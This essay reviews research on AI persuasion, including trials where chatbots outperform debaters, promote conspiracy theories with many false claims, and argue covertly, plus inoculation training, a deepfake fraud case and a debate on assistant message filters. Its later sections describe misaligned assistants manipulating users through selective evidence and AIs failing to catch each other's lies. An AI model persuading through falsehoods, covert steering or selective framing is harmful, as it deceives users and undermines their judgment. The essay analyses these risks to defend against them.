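A hard search for persuasive messages should eventually move people much further than ordinary persuaders do if human judgment has exploitable flaws, but it should soon stop producing gains if people are hard to manipulate. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people, mostly by having AI systems argue with them by text.

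### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. One proposal, cited in the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* newsletter, was to legalize assisted suicide even if some ill or disabled people feel pressure to choose it. Each participant then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, without being told which it was, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

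The human persuaders had a financial incentive to try hard, as the best in most groups could win £1,000. Eighty-seven of them were the top performers among 1,154 people in an online persuasion tournament. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the proposals themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

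| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift, in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 3.3 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.4 to 8.5 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.8 to 8.7 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 6.8 to 9.7 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 7.7 to 11.8 |

The AI systems shifted agreement by about 13 points. In the main analysis, no human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

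These are points on a rating scale, not percentages of people, but many people also changed sides. Among those who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. A move from 45 to 55 counts as changing sides, so this does not show that the AI converted firm opponents.

After their defeat, the coached debaters spent eight hours practicing against the AI, seeing which of their own conversations had worked, and looking up what the AI would have written at any point in them. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but did not become measurably more persuasive. Their estimated gain was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

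### The same AI at human speed

Debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made some of the AI systems write about 55 words at a time and wait about 92 seconds before replying. These systems' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

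The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments, and how much they had learned, about 12 points lower. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

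The quantity of facts is therefore the most likely cause of the AI's advantage, but the experiment does not isolate it, because shorter messages also leave less room for explanation and slower ones give people time to think of objections. A cleaner test would change only the number of claims and keep length and speed the same.

It is also unclear why more claims should make a message more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include the one fact that matters to a particular person. If that is the reason, the AI resembles the attacker who sends many drafts, except that it fits them all into one conversation.

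Extra claims probably bring diminishing returns. Making about three times as many claims was associated with a gain of about 4 points. If each further tripling adds another 4 points, the next 4 would take more than 110 claims, or about eight a minute throughout the conversation.

### Getting people to act

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

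*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, on getting British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

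The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts about the issue was one of the best ways to raise support for a petition. It was the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI can therefore change what people do without changing a considered belief. Someone who has long wanted nuclear disarmament may be making no mistake by signing a petition for it at a chatbot's suggestion.

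### More persuasive, less accurate

An earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), compared ways of making AI more persuasive. In it, 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes.

| Change to the AI | Gain, in points |
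|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Sending the best of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Choosing among replies is the closest these trials came to an attacker's search. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a far larger commercial model. It helped commercial models much less, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to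 matter.

Information about the user helped only a little, though many people expect AI to persuade by tailoring its message to each person. But the models had only a participant's opinion, the reason for it and sometimes nine facts such as age and party. A friend, or a chatbot someone has confided in for a year, would have far more information.

The researchers also used AI to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When told to use facts, the later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78 percent to 62 percent.

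The false claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made slightly more false claims but did not persuade people more. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of true ones. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first, and about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

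### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI could reduce belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Later variations of the experiment suggested that facts and evidence were the main reason for the effect. The conversations also reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

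Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method when few facts were available. Within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, they recruited a total of 1,514 Americans with conspiratorial views about one of the events. On a 100-point scale, talking to the AI lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts. After the attack on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence and more on advice to be cautious while so little was known. The effect was about the same size, so an AI can change minds without a large supply of facts.

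The same method can promote a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In fact-checking, 91 percent of the theories were rated false. In the first experiment, belief began at about 55 out of 100 and changed as follows.

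| AI system | Change after arguing for | Change after arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

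GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue in favor, and belief fell by 14 points. This result and the one for the truthful GPT-4o show that developers can make a model much worse at misleading people, but an attacker can choose a model without such limits.

Truthfulness gave only partial protection. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 11 to 12 points in the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. The models persuaded people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as the drug company showed the doctor only its successes.

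Most of these changes were modest. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued for a theory, 7 percent of participants moved at least 40 points toward it, and when it argued against one, 16 percent moved at least that far away. In the experiment with the newer models, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguments for a theory had little effect on what people were willing to post, even when they changed what people privately believed. Perhaps participants weren't confident enough in their new belief to risk their reputation on it.

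### How much remains later?

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after the 707-issue project's first experiment and found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, a follow-up to the debater trial surveyed 2,782 of its participants, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

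The conspiracy studies gave mixed evidence on whether the effect of talking to an AI about one event carries over to later events. A second attempt on Trump's life came two months after the first, and participants who had talked to the AI about the first had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues looked for a similar carry-over to a church shooting and found none in their main analysis.

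A persuader who stays in contact could renew a fading effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot raised the subject of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, when a user's message gave it an opening, and then argued for the side the researchers had assigned. This had little effect on users' views.

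One likely reason is that the assistant rarely tried to persuade users. Only 44 percent of users in that group had at least one conversation in which it argued its side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations in eight weeks. If the first such conversation moved a person by 10 points, later ones added nothing, and 40 percent of the effect remained at the end, the average effect across the group would be less than 2 points. The trial is good evidence that occasional covert remarks do not change many minds, but weak evidence about a companion that returns to a subject every evening.

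### Programs that learn to steer people

Two other lines of research use a more literal search, in which a program learns from a model of human responses and then tries its best inputs on real people.

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate people playing a simple game. They then trained a second program to steer the network's choices, and tested that program on human players.

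In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether their choice had won a reward. A program placed the rewards to steer players toward a target square, but it had to place exactly 25 behind each square, so neither was better overall. It rewarded the target when a player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. The 157 players chose the target 70 percent of the time.

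In another game, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 rounds by changing nothing except when the rare shapes appeared. This program did not react to individual players, unlike the one that placed the rewards.

The last game most resembles a swindle. A player decides how much of 20 units to give a partner, the amount triples, and the partner chooses how much to return. Playing the partner over ten rounds, the program repaid generously at first to win trust, then returned less and less, and kept everything in the final round. It earned more than a partner that repaid at random. When the researchers gave it the goal of equal earnings instead, it steered players toward a fairer result.

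These results show that an optimizer can find successful strategies without a theory of human weakness, but that it depends heavily on a good model of people. The program that steered players to the target square 70 percent of the time had managed 76 percent against the imitation of people. A version trained against a standard learning algorithm managed only 58 percent against the same imitation. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used similar trial-and-error training to make even small language models more persuasive in environments built from records of people persuading each other. Those gains may also shrink when the models are used on new people.

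This is far from changing a considered belief. The players had no prior opinion about which square was better, and a player who has often tried one square without winning has good reason to prefer the other. The program also controlled nearly everything they could learn about the game, and few manipulators have that much control outside a laboratory.

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) searched for sentences that would strongly affect the brain areas that process language. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner that measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. The researchers used an older language model, GPT2-XL, to learn to predict the response to any sentence. They then searched about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with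 the lowest.

In three new people, the first set produced 86 percent more activity than ordinary sentences and the second set 98 percent less. In four others, who read the sentences in blocks of one type, the first set produced 13 percent more and the second 57 percent less. The direction was the same, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

Odd sentences such as "Turin loves me not, nor will" raised activity in the language areas, while plain ones such as "We were sitting on the couch" lowered it. These areas seem to respond more when a sentence is surprising or badly formed, which may be part of their normal work. Nobody asked the readers to believe anything, and more activity does not mean more agreement. But a search based on five people's brains found sentences that worked on others, and an attacker who wanted to cause a shared error would need that kind of transfer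 for beliefs.

### When is a change of mind an exploit?

The first security condition allows a person's confidence to rise as far as the evidence justifies. Someone who hears 37 accurate and representative facts about a housing policy and moves 13 points toward it may have reasoned well. If so, an AI that supplies facts faster than any human is more a source of information than an exploit.

Using many false claims may count as an exploit, but it does not always break the condition, because a chatbot that is usually right can deserve some trust. More worryingly, people seemed unable to tell when a chatbot no longer deserved it. In the debater trial, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as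 with true ones.

Selecting only some accurate facts can also violate the condition. The AI in the first conspiracy experiment was assigned a side to defend, yet participants rated it about equally unbiased whether it argued for a theory or against it. They may not have taken into account that it was choosing facts to support its side.

None of the trials measured how much change in belief the evidence justified. A useful experiment would give people the same facts with and without an honest account of how the speaker had selected them. If the account sharply reduced belief, the original change was probably too large.

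The corrections after the conspiracy conversations come closest to such a test. Participants learned that the AI had misled them, and in a second conversation an AI rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. This suggests that the first conversation had persuaded them wrongly by their own standards. But the AI giving the correction was equally persuasive, which may account for some of the fall.

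### What an average shift can hide

An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that one person in five moved 65 and the rest did not move. The first pattern would matter more in a close referendum, while the second would matter more to a thief who needs to fool only one employee. The average also does not show how far the best message for a particular person could move them.

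There is some evidence that people differ in how easily they are persuaded. When Costello and colleagues divided their participants by how easily the AI seemed to persuade them, the difference between arguing for and against a theory was about 39 points in the most persuadable quarter and 17.5 in the least. People who trusted AI more were persuaded more, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. But these are averages of large groups, and the most vulnerable person in a thousand could be much easier to persuade than the rest of the top quarter.

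A shift of a few points is therefore consistent with both main views. Most participants kept most of their original opinion after a capable system had argued with them, which fits the view that people are hard to manipulate. But the search was small, so people may still be exploitable. The method chose the best of 12 replies at each turn, whereas the search that found the flaw in OpenBSD used a thousand runs. It also looked for replies that worked well on average, not for one that would work on a person who had resisted all the others.

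### What short, paid studies leave out

Paid volunteers give a persuader their attention, which is hard to get elsewhere. Most people can close a chat window when a stranger starts arguing about tax policy. The trials may therefore overstate what the same systems would achieve in ordinary life. The debater trial's researchers note that the number of people a message reaches there may matter more than how persuasive it is.

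Other features of the trials could make persuasion look weaker than it can be. The persuaders were strangers who had one short conversation, while a real manipulator may spend months befriending someone. The persuaders also could not threaten anyone, bring in a false witness or cut a person off from their family. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on 770 Italian adults who each talked to an AI in four waves, which should help researchers study whether the effect grows with repeated conversations, though a close relationship involves many more than four.

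High stakes could make people harder or easier to persuade. A chatbot may get someone to agree more with a housing policy, because agreeing has no consequences for them, but fail to persuade them to sell their house. People usually check more carefully when they have more to lose. But fear and urgency can stop them from checking, and scammers often rely on both. Whether people donate part of a £1 bonus or sign a petition is weak evidence of how they would act when the stakes are high.

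The participants also had no particular reason to resist. Those in the later conspiracy trial talked about theories they were unsure of, and nobody had warned them that a hostile system would try to deceive them. A committed opponent, or a bank employee trained to expect fraud, might be much harder to persuade. In the debater trial, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

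Finally, the attackers hardly adapted from one attempt to the next. An AI can adjust its argument to a person's replies, but in these trials it could not study a failed conversation and then approach the same person again under a different identity. The more closely a study resembles a real attack, the harder it is to justify ethically, which limits such experiments.

### Is there a ceiling?

The debater trial refutes the version of the skill-ceiling argument that says the best humans have already reached the limit of persuasion by text, because an AI beat them. But the slowed AI only tied with the debaters. This fits a narrower claim that the best humans are already close to the limit word for word, and that AI gains mainly by saying more. The narrower claim will look stronger if later systems also tie with champion debaters at human length and speed, and it is wrong if they win under those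 restrictions.

If the unrestricted effect has a ceiling, newer models, more facts and larger searches should all add less and less, and the effect should level off well short of full agreement. The evidence so far is mixed. On British policy, the newer systems in the debater trial did no better than the 15.9 points estimated for the best combination in 2025, although the issues and methods differed. On conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised belief by more than 20 points, compared with about 12 for the older GPT-4o. This comparison is also between separate experiments, and all of these systems are older than today's best.

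Another way to test for a ceiling on persuasion is to try persuading the same people repeatedly. A ceiling is more likely if the tenth conversation adds almost nothing to the effect of the first, even among people who keep talking willingly, and less likely if the changes accumulate, last for months and spread to decisions that require some sacrifice.

The most informative experiment would have an attacker keep trying new approaches on people who have good reasons to resist and can freely ask others for advice. If thousands of attempts persuaded almost none of them, the claim that people are hard to manipulate would have passed a far stricter test than any so far. If the attacker learned to persuade most of them, and the same methods then worked on new people, the limit on persuasion would be too high to offer much protection.

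## What training, procedures and assisting software add

Nearly everyone in the persuasion trials faced the persuader with no preparation, no rules to follow and nobody to consult. Outside a laboratory, people often have help. Training can improve their judgment before a message arrives, software can examine the message before they read it, and procedures can limit what they do once they believe it.

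### Practicing on a weakened example

In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could become resistant to persuasion roughly as vaccinated people become resistant to a virus. This kind of training, which psychologists call inoculation, warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example and explains what is wrong with it. For *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, for example, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) made a 19-second video that uses the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" to warn viewers about posts that persuade by frightening people. Such training serves the first security condition, that no bad argument should raise belief beyond what the argument supports.

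The protection from inoculation fades over time. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. In one, participants saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. Those who saw it without preparation lowered their estimate of scientific agreement from 84 to 80 percent, while those who had just read an inoculation text raised theirs from 85 to 92 percent. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

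| Inoculation | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the climate petition | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game about six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (may be zero) | No reliable effect |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not reported | 0.23 |
| The same video, with a reminder of how the technique works | Not reported | Not reported | 0.44 |

An effect of 0.74 means the average inoculated person did better than about 77 percent of the comparison group. For an effect of 0.28, the figure is 61 percent. How much of the lesson people remembered was the best predictor of how long it worked. A reminder that misinformation is a threat, without the explanation, added almost nothing.

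On Instagram the effect seemed to last much longer. Van der Linden and colleagues showed their video as an advertisement to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34, then asked some of them in a poll whether a new headline was manipulative. About 60 percent of those who had watched at least half the video answered correctly, compared with 38 percent of a control group. Five months later the figures were 66 and 44 percent. But only about 1 percent of users answered the poll, and the researchers could not assign people to the groups purely at random. The poll also contained only one headline, which was fake, so someone who had learned to call every headline manipulative would have answered correctly.

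An earlier field study on YouTube, reported in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022), found a gain of only 5 to 10 percent within a day. Both field studies asked people directly about manipulation, a prompt that people don't get when scrolling through a feed. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) found that inoculation helped people much less in that setting.

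### Better judgment or more suspicion?

People can reject more false news either by getting better at telling it from true news or by becoming more distrustful of all news, and signal detection theory measures the two separately. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) used it to reanalyze five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two games that expose players to the techniques of misinformation. When the true and false items were comparable, players called more of both false but became no better at telling them apart.

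Four teams of Canadian students then tested *Bad News* on 353 people. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) report in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* that playing it lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true ones by 0.51. Anyone who reads mostly true news would lose more than they gain from this. If 95 of every 100 items are true, a person who rejects an extra tenth of all items will avoid one more false item in every 200 but wrongly reject 19 more true ones.

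Inoculation researchers replied with a much larger reanalysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026). They combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. The psychologist Tom Stafford found this fairly persuasive, but he points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the inoculation researchers' own group. If their fake headlines were unrealistically obvious, for instance, adding more such experiments would not correct the problem.

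A flaw of this kind may explain one disputed result. A study of 1,002 Indians found that *Bad News* improved discrimination by 0.45 standard deviations, but everyone judged the same set of headlines before the game and the same different set afterwards, and the later set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the test with 150 Indians, gave half of them the sets in the opposite order, and found no improvement. Their study was large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but could easily have missed one of 0.1.

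A separate review of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that belief in misinformation fell by 0.36 standard deviations while belief in real information rose by 0.20. General suspicion cannot explain the increased belief in real information. Most likely, some inoculation, especially by video, slightly improves judgment, and the games on their own do little except make people warier.

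None of these studies included an attacker who adapted to the training. *Bad News* is free online, so a manipulator can play it and avoid the six techniques it teaches. Even a large benefit would not stop an attacker who can try many drafts of a bad argument. If training halved each draft's chance of success from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the attacker would need 139 independent drafts instead of 69 for an even chance that at least one succeeds.

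### A three-minute lesson

*Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) tested training designed for threats from AI. The lesson taught 76 Americans to think about a problem before asking an AI, and to check important information with an independent source before acting on it. Another 75 had a lesson of the same length on passwords, backups and software updates. On an 18-question quiz straight afterwards, the first group averaged 65.3 percent and the second 57.4 percent, a difference of about one and a half questions, or 0.52 standard deviations.

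Much of the gain had little to do with resisting deception. The biggest improvement, from 36 to 52 percent, was on questions about ethical responsibility, where the scoring rewarded answers that applied the lesson's principles. On questions about recognizing threats, the gap was only 4 points and could easily be due to chance. Aydin did not try to deceive the participants or test them again later, so the trial shows that people can learn the advice in three minutes, but not that they will follow it when a scammer is hurrying them.

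### Checks that work on a deceived person

In January 2024 a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. On a video call he saw what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. According to the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the scammers had prepared the whole meeting in advance from public recordings, so nobody on the call responded to him. The scammers, who never broke into Arup's computers, ended the call on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week.

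The employee's first suspicion was right, but the company still lost the money. A rule could have prevented the loss without making him any better at spotting fraud. For example, the payment system could have blocked any payment of more than HK$1 million to a new account until a colleague had phoned the person who ordered it, using a number from the company's own directory. The real finance chief would have said that there was no such order. Staff eventually discovered the fraud in much this way. The Macao government's *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam* says that they learned the truth when they communicated with headquarters, but by then the money had gone.

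Other common checks would have been less reliable. The Standard reported that the scammers had told other employees to attend the meeting too, so a second person asked to approve the payments might have believed the same fake. A second approver adds much protection only if they check the request through a channel the scammers don't control. Holding each payment for a day would probably have changed nothing, because the employee kept paying for a week without discovering the fraud. Holding payments for a month might have saved most of the money, but it would also have delayed payments to every genuine supplier.

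Hong Kong's police advise people to ask a video caller to turn their head, and to watch the picture for distortions. This works only while fakes are imperfect. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, says in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that he made a live fake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software, though it was not very convincing. The police also advise people to verify by phone. A similar check, calling the person's directory number, would work even against a perfect fake.

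A procedure can therefore be secure even when the person following it is deceived. The call-back rule blocks a fraudulent payment whatever the employee believes, much as the repair to FFmpeg blocks a dangerous frame whatever else the file contains. The employee has still failed the condition on bad arguments or trusted a good forgery, but the mistake no longer costs HK$200 million. This works only if the rule covers every large payment, including those that seem genuine, and the employee can't waive it. Otherwise scammers could bypass the rule by persuading the employee that a transaction is too secret for the usual call.

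An attacker can still target the rule itself, for example by changing the phone number in the directory. Splitting HK$200 million into payments below the limit would take at least 200 payments, which someone might notice. If a company makes 200 large payments a month and each call takes ten minutes, the rule will also take up about 33 hours of staff time a month.

Separate checks also help meet the condition on shared errors, because one fake video no longer misleads everyone whose approval the thief needs. Waiting periods can help against persuasion as well as fraud. A chatbot's effect on opinions fades, so someone who waited a month before an irreversible decision might feel less than half of the original effect, as long as the persuader could not keep renewing it.

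But an organization can block only actions that it can define. It can hold a payment until someone confirms it by phone, but it has no similar check for when a person changes their religion or decides that their family is against them.

### An assistant that reads messages first

Software might help in those cases. Christiano has imagined a future in which automated systems screen most messages before he sees them, explain the effect each is meant to have, and help him decide how to respond or whether to read it at all. This would give people something like the sandbox they lack, and so help meet the condition on harmful states. For example, the software could reduce a graphic account of a plane crash to one mild sentence.

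Dai asked how such a system would recognize an AI that was slowly converting Christiano to some ideology through seemingly ordinary conversation. Christiano answered that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing it. Suppose the attacker's AI writes a hundred messages and sends the one it expects to mislead Christiano most. To choose that message, it has to predict how each would affect him. An equally capable assistant with the same information would make the same prediction, and could explain the error, add a warning or hold the message back.

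Christiano also gave a more formal version. Let X be the judgment a person would reach after ideal reflection, X′ the judgment they actually reach, and X″ the assistant's best estimate of X, which it acts on. If the assistant knows everything the attacker knows, no message can push X″ in a direction the attacker can predict, because the assistant will already have corrected for it. For example, suppose a sales letter raises everyone's rating of a loan by 15 points out of 100, whatever the loan's merits. If a customer who has read it rates the loan at 70, the assistant treats the rating as 55. The customer has still been misled, so this correction protects them only if the assistant acts for them or they take its advice.

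The argument fails if the assistant is weaker than the attacker. A criminal can pay for the best model available while the target relies on the assistant that came with their phone.

The assistant can also fail if the attacker knows more than it does about the target or about the messages the attacker chose not to send. Suppose an attacker writes eight natural replies at each turn and sends the most persuasive. The assistant sees one reasonable reply and can't know about the other seven. Christiano expected the pattern to show up over time. Over ten turns, an honest speaker's replies would all fall by chance in the more persuasive half of what they might have said in only one of 1,024 conversations. This attacker's replies would do so in about 96 percent of conversations. However, a sincere believer also argues for the same conclusion every time. Christiano accepted that an assistant may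 be unable to distinguish selection from good reasons when the right answer depends on things only other people know.

Dai was most worried about moral and philosophical arguments, where neither the person nor the assistant may be able to detect a mistake. An attacker needs to know only which arguments persuade, not which answer is right. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) suggests that language models can persuade without understanding arguments. The models it tested swayed both debate opponents and audiences, but could not show that they understood how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises.

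Christiano's assistant could still predict, without judging the argument, that a message will change someone's mind. But good arguments change minds too. Researchers trained a model to pick the most persuasive of 12 replies. The same model could be used to put warnings on such replies, but it would also flag an excellent case for seeing a doctor. An assistant that blocked the most persuasive messages would block some of the messages people need most.

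Dai considered a filter that instead learns what a person would normally say and flags anything unusual as a sign of manipulation. If everyone used one and a woman honestly changed her mind about a moral question, her assistant might warn her that telling her friends would make their filters more likely to block her. What people could discuss would then depend on the filters' predictions. A bad filter would also be hard to correct, because a proposal to change it could look like an attack. Christiano preferred to judge a message by its likely effects rather than by whether its sender seemed compromised. This avoids part of the problem but requires a workable account of good reflection.

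### Who checks the assistant?

An assistant that chooses what a person reads is also well placed to manipulate them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that an AI with aims of its own might not have to lie. It could highlight some evidence and leave out the rest, as the chatbots did when Costello and colleagues had them promote conspiracy theories. If it summarizes a person's messages, that person may never see what it left out.

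The person then has to ask whether the assistant is secure, just as they had asked about themselves. A second assistant could check the first, but something would have to check the second. The same essay also doubts that two AIs would reliably catch each other's lies, even if they were not cooperating. The chain of checks can end with a program simple enough to verify completely, such as a proof checker, but a program that understands everyday messages is far more complex.

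Moving the problem to software may still be worthwhile, because researchers can attack a copy of an assistant a million times without hurting anyone. But an attacker who obtains a copy can practice on it too. An assistant that millions of people use could also help each of them meet the condition on bad arguments but make the condition on shared errors harder to meet, because they would all rely on the same adviser.

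An error by the assistant does less damage when the assistant cannot override the other checks. If it identifies a fake finance chief as genuine, the payment system should still block the transfer until someone has phoned to confirm the request.

### When good arguments stop counting

People without a trustworthy assistant might respond to persuasive AI by trusting arguments less. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that this has a downside even for people whom nobody has manipulated. It starts from the claims that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes and that such systems may well not be reliably truthful. If arguments from such systems become common, finding an argument convincing will be a much weaker reason to believe it.

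Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. The street-cleaning truck was an example, because it undermined the wet street as evidence of rain. A patient may read a convincing and correct argument that two of her medicines are dangerous together. If she knows that an AI could have argued the opposite just as convincingly, she has less reason to stop taking them. Refusing to be convinced made sense for eccentric theories of ancient history, but the policy would then spread to matters on which people need to learn from others.

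The loss depends on how many such arguments there are. Suppose 90 percent of the convincing arguments a person meets have true conclusions, and AI adds an equal number of which only half do. A convincing argument then has a true conclusion 70 percent of the time, which is still useful. If AI arguments outnumber the others by nine to one, that falls to 54 percent, hardly better than a coin toss. The paper also predicts that persuasive AI will encourage motivated reasoning, which is plausible if anyone can request a convincing case for whatever they already want to believe.

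These percentages assume that people can't tell where an argument came from. But the patient can phone her pharmacist, whose track record she knows, and ask about the two medicines. That helps as long as the pharmacist doesn't get the answer from the same AI.

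## How manipulation risk should be assessed

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot on 1,000 people and reports that it shifts their opinions by an average of 2 points out of 100. This small average leaves out most of what a security engineer would ask, including how much effort went into making the chatbot persuasive, what happened to the person whose opinions shifted most, and how much better a second attempt might do.

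### What a security test would report

A test result is hard to interpret without a threat model. A fraudster who writes to a million strangers needs only a handful of them to believe him. A foreign intelligence service may be willing to spend a year trying to influence one official. A companion app can harm its loneliest users without any attacker, because its makers trained it to keep people talking. An experiment in which strangers chat for ten minutes about housing policy is some guide to what the fraudster could do, but almost none to what the intelligence service could do.

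Suppose a bank hires testers to play a fraudster. They may spend up to $2,000 and contact 400 clerks as often as they like for a month, and they succeed if money reaches an account they control. Eight clerks believe them and order a payment, but the bank's rule of phoning to confirm stops seven of the payments. The testers spent the full $2,000, which is $250 for each clerk they deceived and $2,000 for the one theft that worked. If such a theft brings in $50,000, the bank is not secure against this fraudster, even though 98 percent of the clerks resisted.

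The $250 figure measures the clerks' judgment, while the $2,000 figure measures the whole procedure around the payment. A bank that assessed only its clerks might pay for more training when a stricter phoning rule would protect it better.

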